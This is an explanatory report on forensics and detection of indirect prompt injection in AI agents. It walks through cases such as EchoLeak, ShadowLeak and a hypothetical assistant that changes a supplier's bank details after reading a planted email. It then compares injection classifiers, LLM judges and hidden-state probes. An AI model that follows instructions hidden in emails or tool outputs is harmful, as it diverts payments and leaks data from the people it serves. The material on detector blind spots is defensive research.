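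A tool-call trace closes much of this gap by listing the calls in order, with each call's inputs and the identity it used. In the wholesaler's case, the trace might show that the assistant read an outside email and then called the payment tool with an account number that was in neither Mira's request nor the purchase order. That sequence would justify a closer look even though her user account was valid throughout.

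Activity is even harder to attribute when an agent doesn't require a login. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook includes a search for such agents, because investigators may be unable to link the agents' activity to a named person.

### When the action happens on the provider's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature carries out long research tasks and can read a user's connected accounts. In September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced a flaw it called ShadowLeak, in which an email containing instructions could make the feature send private data to an outsider. The attack required Deep Research to process the email, but the victim didn't have to open it.

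The data left from OpenAI's servers, where Deep Research runs, so a company monitoring its own computers and network would have seen only an employee using ChatGPT. Radware concluded that business customers would find such an attack nearly impossible to detect.

That conclusion applies to customers, not to OpenAI, whose servers handled both the email and the outgoing data. OpenAI could have recorded the whole run, though Radware's announcement doesn't discuss what OpenAI kept. The announcement describes Radware's own demonstration and mentions no victims.

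Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, and OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September. Attacks could still run out of the customer's sight after the fix. In January, Radware (2026) disclosed ZombieAgent, a related ChatGPT flaw that also worked from OpenAI's servers and could alter the assistant's memory.

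Customers can only close this gap with records from the provider. Microsoft creates an audit log for Copilot automatically, and its documentation gives a good idea of what such a log can cover. According to Microsoft, the log lists:

- the user, the time and the application
- the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed
- the agent's version and the model's name and version
- whether Microsoft's own detector found an injection in a particular resource.

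The list of resources is the most useful part for an investigator, since it can lead back to the email that carried the instructions. The injection flag is weaker evidence because it records only what the detector caught. An email the detector missed looks like any other in the log.

The common log fields in Microsoft's documentation don't include the system prompt or the words of the conversation. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* describes the omission of prompts as deliberate. This keeps private conversations out of a log that many administrators can search. TechInformed reports that the playbook sends investigators who need the text to separate tools, such as the one companies use to collect evidence for lawsuits.

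Coverage also depends on who made the AI application. Microsoft includes audit records for its own products in the standard service. For other companies' AI applications, the customer must turn on a paid option, and Microsoft then keeps the records for 180 days.

A log can also have gaps its users don't know about. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a flaw, published by the researcher Zack Korman, that let someone get Copilot to use a file without its name appearing in the audit record. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes access with no log entry at all. In both cases, an investigator would find no sign that Copilot had accessed the file.

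According to the database, the fix came on 17 August 2025 and Microsoft chose not to notify customers. If so, a company investigating an earlier leak could have relied on an incomplete log without knowing it.

### When an instruction changes outside the release process

Version control shows which system prompt a company approved, but it doesn't prove which text the model received. Someone may have edited the live copy directly, as CodeWall said an outsider could have done to McKinsey's Lilli, and changed it back before anyone compared it with the approved version.

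A hash, a short value calculated from a text, can reveal such an edit because changing even one character changes the hash. When the company releases the prompt, it calculates the hash of the approved text, h₀. On every run, the application hashes the prompt it is about to send and logs the result, h. If h differs from h₀, the model received something other than the approved text.

Because the log has a value for every run, it shows when a temporary edit began and ended. An investigator can then list the conversations in between and recheck their answers.

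The method works only if the application hashes the text immediately before sending it, since a check on the stored copy would miss later changes. The approved hash must also be kept where an intruder with access to the prompt can't change it. Many system prompts contain details that change, such as the date or the user's name, so developers have to hash the fixed part separately to avoid constant false alarms.

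A hash can't be turned back into text, so the company still needs copies of the prompts to find out what changed. The hash also won't reveal a harmful edit that a careless reviewer approved.

Records should cover an agent's settings as well as its prompts. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log changes to an agent's authentication, its conversation logging, the people it was shared with, and its published version (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio logged all four.

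The omissions were worse in combination because someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log without creating a record of either change. Copilot's usual interaction record wouldn't have helped, because it requires a logged-in user.

Microsoft rated the problem "Important" and had fixed it by 5 October. Datadog confirmed the fix, then found in November that two of the four events, the changes to authentication and to conversation logging, were again missing or appeared only occasionally. Microsoft worked on a further fix, but told Datadog on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Datadog still saw the fault when it published its findings eight days later. Companies can find out whether they are affected by changing a setting on a test agent and looking for the log entry a day later, which is how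 Datadog found the gap.

In AgentForger, the attack on ChatGPT's agent builder, a forged request created an agent that nobody at the company had intended to create. An alert about the new agent, sent to its supposed creator, might have exposed it within minutes. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook includes searches that list active agents and identify those with MCP tools.

These alerts don't help if an outsider alters an existing agent. During the 2025 gap, Copilot Studio logged the creation of agents but not changes to them, so an alert on new agents would still have worked.

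### When the answer looks ordinary

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of an injection designed to go unnoticed by the user. Researchers at Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the case from public reports. An outsider sent an employee an email worded like ordinary business correspondence. If Copilot later used that email to answer a question, its answer could include internal data in a form that the employee's software would send out automatically.

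Each of the three checks on an injection could have failed. The employee would have seen a useful answer that didn't mention the email, with at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft's injection detector missed the message. The data left through one of Microsoft's own services, so anyone checking the network log later would have found traffic to a trusted address.

Aim Security reported the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything, and published its advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It was better placed to judge this than its customers, but Reddy and Gujral don't describe how it looked for evidence.

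An injection can be worth recording even if it steals nothing. Microsoft (2026) described a fictional financial analyst who asks an AI tool to summarize a news article. The link contains an instruction to make the summary negative, in a part of the address that browsers don't send to the website, so the website's log can't contain it. The analyst gets a plausible but slanted summary, and only the AI tool's own record of what it gave the model would show the instruction.

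Provenance labels fill this gap. Before the application combines pieces of text, it labels each one with its source, who could have written it and whether the company controls that source. The log stores these labels with the run. In the EchoLeak case, the log would have shown that a message from an unknown outside sender contributed to an answer about internal projects, regardless of what the answer disclosed. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing data for this purpose.

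A label that only points to a source may not be enough, because the sender can change a web page after the agent reads it, and an employee can delete an email. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the text for as long as it might want to investigate, or at least a hash, which would confirm whether a copy found elsewhere matches the original.

Keeping copies of everything an assistant has read is risky because it gathers the company's most sensitive documents in one place, where an outsider who gained access could read them without using an injection. Companies can limit the risk by storing this text separately from the main log, letting fewer people read it, and deleting it sooner.

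Provenance labels also can't prove what caused a tool call. They show that an email was in the model's context when it called the tool, along with perhaps twenty other documents. To test whether the email mattered, an investigator can repeat the run with and without it, in a test system with the tools disconnected. Models don't always give the same answer to the same input, so each version needs several repeats, and the result is less reliable if the provider has since replaced the model.

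### Searching old logs for a known pattern

Once researchers publish a new kind of injection, companies can search their records for earlier examples. In February, Microsoft (2026) published guidance on searching for what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some websites had added "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source.

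Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links that appeared in email traffic. They came from 31 real companies trying to promote themselves, including one security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many assistants saved the instruction. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time.

Under the guidance, security teams search email, chat messages and records of clicked links for URLs that open an assistant with a prompt about remembering or trusting a source. A match in the email records shows that someone received such a link, and a match in the click records shows that someone opened it, but neither proves that the assistant's memory changed. To check whether it did, the user has to look at the list of saved memories, which most assistants display in their settings.

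A search can go back only as far as the company's records do. Microsoft's sample searches cover a week, and users can extend them to 30 days. The memory may last much longer. In Microsoft's fictional example, an executive acts on a biased recommendation weeks after clicking the button.

EchoLeak shows how much the limit on how long records are kept can matter. Microsoft fixed the flaw during May, and the advisory came out in June. A company that began searching that day with 30 days of records could have gone back only to 12 May, missing most of the period when an attacker could have used the flaw. With 180 days of records, it could have searched back to mid-December 2024, before Aim Security reported the flaw.

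Searches for known phrases also produce many false matches. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches but confirmed only 12,075 (43%) as instructions meant for an AI system. The false matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. A company's mail is likely to contain similar material, especially if its security staff subscribe to newsletters on the subject.

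The same kind of search misses injections with unfamiliar wording. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which was written to look like a message to a person. Searching by sender, source or unusual sequence of tool calls doesn't depend on wording, but it requires the fuller records described above.

### How common injection is in real use

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best public count of injections on web pages. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, about eight per million addresses searched. Adding results from the scanning services Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. They searched for known phrases, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

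Few of these injections look like attempts to steal. In the Common Crawl data, website operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites, while visitors had added under 2% through comments and similar features. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify bots, and about 1,500 to promote somebody's reputation. Roughly 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

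The injections also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarized pages containing injections. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. When the input preserved the structure of the page, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The injections were mass-produced and aimed at any bot that read the page, so these results don't show how often an attack written for one company's agent would succeed.

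The security company Check Point reports a much higher figure. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026), detections of longer malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of the prompts the company observed in May. Check Point interprets this as a sign that indirect injection is increasing, because longer texts are more typical of attacks delivered through documents and agents.

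The interpretation is plausible, but it is inferred from length. Check Point's public summary doesn't give the number of prompts or the detector's false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it flags. The false-positive rate matters at such low levels because a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a hundred would report a rate of about 1% even if there were no attacks. Changes in the detector or in Check Point's customers between March and May could also account for some of the rise.

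Check Point's rate is about a thousand times the rate on web pages, but the two don't contradict each other. Check Point's rate is the share of prompts sent to AI systems that a detector flagged, while the web rate is the share of public pages that people confirmed after checking the matches. A private email to a purchasing assistant, for example, would never appear in a web archive.

Neither count can establish how many injections went unnoticed. The number of items a detector flags is

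D = sA + fN,

where A is the number of attacks, s is the share of them that the detector catches, N is the number of harmless items and f is the false-positive rate. Publishing D alone leaves A unknown. Suppose a company has confirmed 1,000 detections as genuine attacks, which removes the false positives. If its detector catches 90% of attacks, it missed about 111. If it catches 10%, it missed 9,000. The 1,000 cases look the same either way.

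A trend in detections has the same weakness. A fivefold rise in genuine detections could mean five times as many attacks, or the same number of attacks and an improved detector that catches 50% of them instead of 10%.

Companies can estimate s by planting harmless test injections and counting how many the detector finds, but the estimate holds only for the kinds of injection that the testers thought of. A company can also work backward from harm, for example by tracing every wrong payment to its cause. This may reveal injections that no detector flagged, provided the company has the records to recognize them.

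### One wrong payment, investigated twice

Suppose the wholesaler's assistant schedules an $18,400 payment for a supplier's invoice. Five weeks later, the supplier complains that the money never arrived. It went to an account that the supplier doesn't recognize.

In the first version, the wholesaler has only ordinary logs. They show that Mira logged in from her usual computer at 10:42 and used the assistant. At 10:44 the payment tool accepted her permission and scheduled the transfer. The account was on file for that supplier, so the payment didn't break the rule in the system prompt. The supplier file contains the new account number but doesn't record who entered it.

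The investigator can confirm the payment, but several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Mira may have entered the wrong account or committed fraud. Someone may have taken over her session. An intruder may have rewritten the system prompt and later restored it, or an email may have contained an injection. The email may also have contained false bank details but no instructions, and the assistant copied them. The current system prompt looks normal, and Mira has deleted most of that month's mail. The investigator can't responsibly report a prompt injection or rule one out, and Mira remains under suspicion.

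In the second version, the wholesaler has kept provenance records, and one run identifier connects everything that happened between 10:42 and 10:44. Mira asked the model to compare an invoice with the order and pay it if they matched. The system prompt's hash matches the approved one, so it is very unlikely that the prompt was rewritten. The model read a purchase order, labeled internal, and an email, labeled external. The trace then shows two tool calls under Mira's permission. The first replaced the supplier's bank details, which she hadn't asked for, and the second made the payment.

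The stored copy of the email includes a paragraph instructing the assistant to update the account before paying. In a test system, the investigator repeats the run ten times with that paragraph and ten times without it. The assistant changes the bank details in eight of the ten runs with the paragraph and in none of the runs without it.

The investigator can now report that an injection in the email very probably caused the payment. Mira's request was a normal one, and she has nothing further to answer for unless evidence links her to the email. The investigator then searches for other runs that read mail from the same sender and finds two. One changed nothing. The other replaced a second supplier's bank details for an invoice due the following week, so the wholesaler can stop that payment.

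The wholesaler can't identify the attacker from these records. The email came from the supplier's real address, which could mean that an intruder had taken over the mailbox or that somebody at the supplier wrote it. Determining which requires the supplier's login records. The search also covered only one sender, so the wholesaler can't tell whether a different email, with different wording, has influenced another run.

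## Detectors that read the incoming text

The wholesaler's investigation began five weeks after the money was gone. A detector has to flag the supplier's email as an injection much earlier, after the mail tool returns it but before the model reads it. Detectors that work from the text alone are the easiest to add because they sit between the tools and the agent and require no change to either.

### How a classifier and a judge score a tool output

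Text classifiers that detect prompt injections are usually small language models. Developers train them on thousands of labeled examples, some harmless and some containing injections, until their scores separate the two. Li and Liu (2024) trained the classifier in *InjecGuard* on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections.

When the mail tool returns the supplier's email, the application first sends the text to the classifier, which computes a score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (injection). If the score is above a set threshold, the application treats the email as an injection and either drops it or stops the task and asks a person. Otherwise the agent reads the email as usual.

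The classifier usually receives only the tool output. If the email contains a request to update the supplier's bank details, the classifier cannot check whether Mira wanted that.

A general language model can make that comparison. The application gives this model, called a judge, Mira's request together with the email, and asks whether the email tries to make the assistant do something she didn't request. To get a score instead of a bare answer, the application reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

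score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

A judge has more information but takes longer. In Li and Liu's tests, their classifier took about 15 milliseconds per text, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, took 7.9 seconds. Some deployments therefore use both. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe a fast filter that screens every tool output and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower second check.

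### Two error rates and one threshold

Besides its false-positive rate on harmless texts, a detector has a true-positive rate, the share of injected texts that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a program that flagged everything would have a true-positive rate of 100% but would also flag every harmless text.

Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives, but it also reduces detection, sometimes sharply. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026; a different Liu co-wrote *InjecGuard*) reports results for the classifier PIGuard on one set of simulated office and banking tasks. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of injected tool outputs but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless ones. With the threshold high enough to bring false positives down to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injected outputs.

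An operator can set a threshold without examples of attacks by scoring a large sample of ordinary tool outputs and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. This assumes that the sample contains few injections and that later traffic will resemble it.

### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

Almost all of an agent's tool outputs are harmless, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the wholesaler's agents read 1,000,000 tool outputs, of which 1,000 contain injections. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 raises 9,990 false alarms.

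If the detector catches 82.2% of the injections, it also raises 822 real alarms. The share of alarms that are real is then

822 / (822 + 9,990) ≈ 7.6%.

A detector that catches 2.1% of injections raises 21 real alarms among the same 9,990 false ones, so about 0.2% of its alarms are real. Someone investigating them would check nearly 500 alarms for each injection found.

The rate of one injection per thousand outputs is also an assumption, and it may be high. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about eight web pages per million. At that rate, the better detector would raise six or seven real alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million outputs.

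The cost to users depends on how many outputs a task involves. If a harmless task reads ten tool outputs and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Errors are probably correlated, since a detector that wrongly flags a routine confirmation message will tend to flag it every time. False alarms would then affect fewer kinds of task than independent errors would, but those tasks would fail repeatedly.

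For this reason, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, its own classifier caught 65.3% of injections, while the best earlier detector, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 9.4%. In the million-output example, the PromptShield classifier would raise 653 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 40% of its alarms would be true. But the test left out tool calls, so the wholesaler couldn't assume the same result for its agent.

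Jacob and colleagues also point out that the burden of false alarms depends on who runs the detector. A company can limit screening to the applications that read outside text. A model provider that screens all its traffic must also check ordinary chat, where injections are unlikely because users seldom attack themselves, so nearly every alarm would be false.

### How a balanced test hides false alarms

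Many published comparisons use roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai tested open-source detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found PIGuard effective against indirect injection. On emails, PIGuard caught 96% of attacks, and 79% of the texts it flagged were attacks.

The second figure is high only because half the test consisted of attacks. The test had 11,250 attacks and 11,248 harmless prompts, so the figure implies that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Li and Liu reported a similar rate for their own classifier on harmless prompts from the same project. If PIGuard flagged a quarter of the wholesaler's harmless tool outputs, it would raise about 250,000 false alarms per million outputs, and only about 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

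Another weakness of the test was that the attacks were in emails and tables from a benchmark called BIPIA, while the harmless examples were prompts from a different collection. A detector could therefore do well partly by telling emails and tables apart from prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes this as a general problem: when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless texts, any feature that identifies the dataset also shows whether a text is an attack.

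### Three benchmarks built for other purposes

Liu tested whether scores like these predict how a detector performs inside an agent. The study covers fifteen detectors and two judges on three public benchmarks that were not designed for this purpose.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, each with the correct sequence of tool calls, and marks places where an outsider could plausibly plant text. When the researchers added a ProtectAI classifier to an agent, the classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

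τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline. It measures whether an agent follows company policy while helping a customer, and it contains no injections. Like AgentDojo, it records the correct actions for each task.

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, which measures whether language models follow instructions hidden in outside content. The benchmark inserts attacks at the beginning, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and programming answers. It has 250 attack instructions, half for training and half for testing. Liu used the emails, tables and programming answers.

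### How Liu labeled the tool outputs

A fair test needs tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. To get them, Liu ran AgentDojo's correct tool calls in a clean copy of each simulated application, without a language model, and saved what the tools returned. This produced 339 outputs, and the same procedure on 675 τ-bench tasks produced 1,533.

To make injected outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's own attacks at the marked points and ran the same calls again. Liu labeled an output injected if it differed from its clean version and harmless if it was identical. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the exact attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search mislabeled every output that carried one kind of attack as harmless. This would have made good detectors appear to raise false alarms.

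τ-bench had no marked points, so Liu put attacks in product names, which an outside seller might write in a real marketplace. The attacks came from another benchmark, InjecAgent, so they shared no authors or templates with those in AgentDojo or BIPIA. The main comparison used 432 injected outputs from AgentDojo, 584 from τ-bench and 2,435 texts from BIPIA.

The detectors were mostly popular downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, plus several released in 2026 for use with agents. They had between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small for a language model. Liu left out two popular classifiers, from Deepset and fmops, because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation in the test.

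### The same detectors on three tests

In this selection from Liu's results, the false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use a threshold that produces 1% false positives on that benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
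| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
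| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but ranked thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo, where it missed 98% of the injections. Prismor and Sheltron nearly swapped places between the two agent benchmarks.

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well one test's ranking of detectors predicts another's. The correlation is the share of detector pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench.

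None of the three correlations was statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Even with a correlation of 0.3, two tests rank about 65% of detector pairs in the same order. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender were among the top three on both agent benchmarks, but a single ranking is a poor basis for choosing between the other detectors.

False alarms were much more consistent. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, meaning that about five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both, although the benchmarks' outputs used different formats and came from different simulated businesses. A detector that often flags one agent's harmless outputs will probably often flag another's.

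A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. On AgentDojo, those alarms would have stopped 69.1% of harmless tasks. PIGuard would have stopped 59.8%, including one in which it gave a score of 1.00 to a tool message that only confirmed a password change.

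### How precise the figures are

A detector that raises no false alarms on n independent harmless items could still have a true false alarm rate as high as about 3/n. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, so its true rate could be as high as 0.9%, or about 9,000 false alarms per million. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533, so its true rate could be as high as about 2,000 per million.

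The detection figures for AgentDojo also depend on very few harmless texts. The comparison used 585 harmless outputs, but these appear to be the same 195 counted once for each of three attack templates. One or two texts with unusually high scores can therefore determine where the 1% threshold falls. As a result, one judge's detection rate of 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

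PIGuard's interval on AgentDojo was 0.0% to 4.4%, so the gap between it and the leading detectors is too large for the choice of threshold to explain. The order of the detectors that caught between 55% and 75% is much less certain.

### What PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had learned from

According to Liu, the ranks change because a detector works on inputs that resemble its training examples. The developers of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough about their training data for Liu to check this.

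PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, half of them with attacks inserted. Li and Liu's paper, which calls the classifier by its earlier name, InjecGuard, lists the same number. Liu searched the data for exact copies of BIPIA's text attacks and found 65 of the 75 from its training half but none from its test half. The main results used only the test half, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorized the answers, but it had learned from emails and tables of the same kind, with attacks of the same style in the same positions. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is normal practice, but the score then describes performance on text like BIPIA's.

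PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new, though nine attacks is a small sample for comparison.

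Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led on both agent benchmarks even though Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attack texts in the five relevant datasets used to train it. Those datasets contained injections planted in documents and tool responses, so the detector had been trained on text in a similar form.

Li and Liu wrote harmless sentences using words that are common in injections, such as "ignore", and found that four open classifiers flagged between 43% and 99% of them, apparently because the classifiers had learned to react to the words. To correct this in their own classifier, Li and Liu tested it on every word and word fragment in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it flagged, and retrained it with 1,000 harmless sentences containing them. Its false alarms on the test sentences fell to about 13%. However, it still flagged the password confirmation, which contained no such word,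 so other misleading cues remained.

Changing the training data can improve a detector even when the classifier stays the same. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless examples that matched the attacks in position and formatting. This improved a text-only filter as well as the detectors they mainly studied, which read a model's hidden states.

Resemblance to the training data doesn't explain every result equally well. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent-style inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet both versions caught more than half the injections on each agent benchmark with almost no false alarms. Liu attributes Prismor's success on AgentDojo to the benchmark's attacks, which openly address the model like the direct injections in Prismor's training data. This explanation is plausible, but Liu proposed it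 after seeing the scores. The leading detectors are also newer than many of the others and differ from them in design, so training data may not be the only reason they perform better.

### What the judges added

Liu's two judges were general-purpose models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the user's request and one tool output. At 1% false positives, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, which was better than most of the classifiers but not the best ones. The Llama judge can't have memorized AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark appeared. Both models are small and old by current standards, and Liu didn't test whether a stronger judge would do better.

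Giving a detector the user's request doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Sheltron can accept the request as an extra input, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. When Liu supplied the request, Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and its false alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. The extra text may have been unlike anything in Sheltron's training data.

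A judge's results also depend on how the operator phrases the question. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the same question. It detected between 11% of indirect injections, with 1.4% false positives, and 93%, with 18.9% false positives. The version that detected the most also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which would make it useless for an assistant that reads mail.

Liu asked only whether the text tries to make the assistant perform actions or tasks the user didn't ask for. This may explain why, on BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of attacks involving harmful code but only 1% of those meant to change the answer to the user's own question. In the wholesaler's case, such a judge might notice an email that requests a payment but miss one that makes the assistant misreport an invoice total.

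Other detectors missed different attacks. Sheltron caught 87% of attacks meant to change an answer and 16% of attacks containing code that would alter the user's system. Attacks that set the model an unrelated task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%.

A judge may be more useful as the second check. In the million-output example, a first filter that catches 82.2% of injections with 1% false positives would send 10,812 outputs to the judge. At its default threshold, the Qwen judge caught 77.5% of AgentDojo's injections and flagged 6.7% of the harmless outputs. If the errors of the filter and the judge were independent, 637 real alarms and 669 false ones would remain. About half the alarms would be real, compared with 7.6% from the filter alone, but the system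 would miss 363 of the 1,000 injections instead of 178. The true result would probably be worse, since a harmless text that triggers one detector may well trigger the other.

### How far the results reach

Both agent benchmarks return tidy, invented records, whereas real tools return long documents and messy web pages. Liu found that format alone can change the false-alarm rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. Labeling a text's source as a tool instead of "other" reduced Sheltron's false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%.

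Changes like these are easy to make, but they can't fix an unsuitable detector. Even without the field names, PIGuard detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate.

Liu tested no commercial detectors, so the ranking excludes products available only as a paid service. The τ-bench attacks were placed in product names, which may also have favored some detectors over others. All the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to any detector, so the detection rates are upper bounds.

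### Choosing a detector

Liu draws four practical rules from the study. A company should first measure false alarms on its own agent's tool outputs and count how many tasks they would stop. The wholesaler could save outputs from ordinary purchasing runs, check that they are harmless, and run each candidate detector on them. To be reasonably confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 varied outputs without a false alarm.

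The next rule is to compare detection rates at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The wholesaler could set each detector's threshold using one set of harmless outputs and check it on another, because a threshold looks better than it is when tested on the data used to choose it. It could then compare the detectors on test injections planted in copies of its own invoices and emails.

Before relying on a detector's published benchmark score, the wholesaler should find out whether the developers trained the detector on that benchmark or on data produced in the same way. For thirteen of the fifteen detectors, the developers hadn't released enough information to tell, which is another reason for the wholesaler to test with its own documents.

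Liu recommends a detector trained on inputs like those it will screen. For agents, Liu favors Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, with Prompt Guard 2 as a consistent but weaker option. Even these detectors missed most of the injections that gave the model an unrelated task. Liu therefore treats a detector as a filter to combine with designs that don't depend on recognizing an injection.

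## Detectors that read the model's internal state

When the wholesaler's agent reads the supplier's email, its model converts the text into long lists of numbers and processes them before producing a reply. A detector can examine these numbers for signs that the model has just read an injection.

### From a hidden state to a score

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer updates a token's hidden state using the hidden states of the tokens before it. The hidden state of the last token before a reply can therefore carry information from the whole conversation, including the system prompt, Mira's request and the email.

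The individual numbers have no labels, but researchers can test whether the whole list reveals a particular fact. They collect hidden states from texts for which they already know that fact, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the numbers. Ye and colleagues used probes to find out which role a model assigns to each passage.

A linear probe is the simplest kind. It takes the hidden state h from one layer just before the agent acts, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results to a constant b:

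z = w·h + b

The function σ then turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88, and a z of −2 gives 0.12. The monitor flags the tool output if the score is above a threshold.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out a typical training recipe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Each example has a label y, which is 1 if the model has read injected text and 0 if it hasn't. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

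−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

For a harmless email, this quantity is 0.92 if the probe gives a score of 0.6, but rises to 4.6 if the score is 0.99, so confident mistakes count most.

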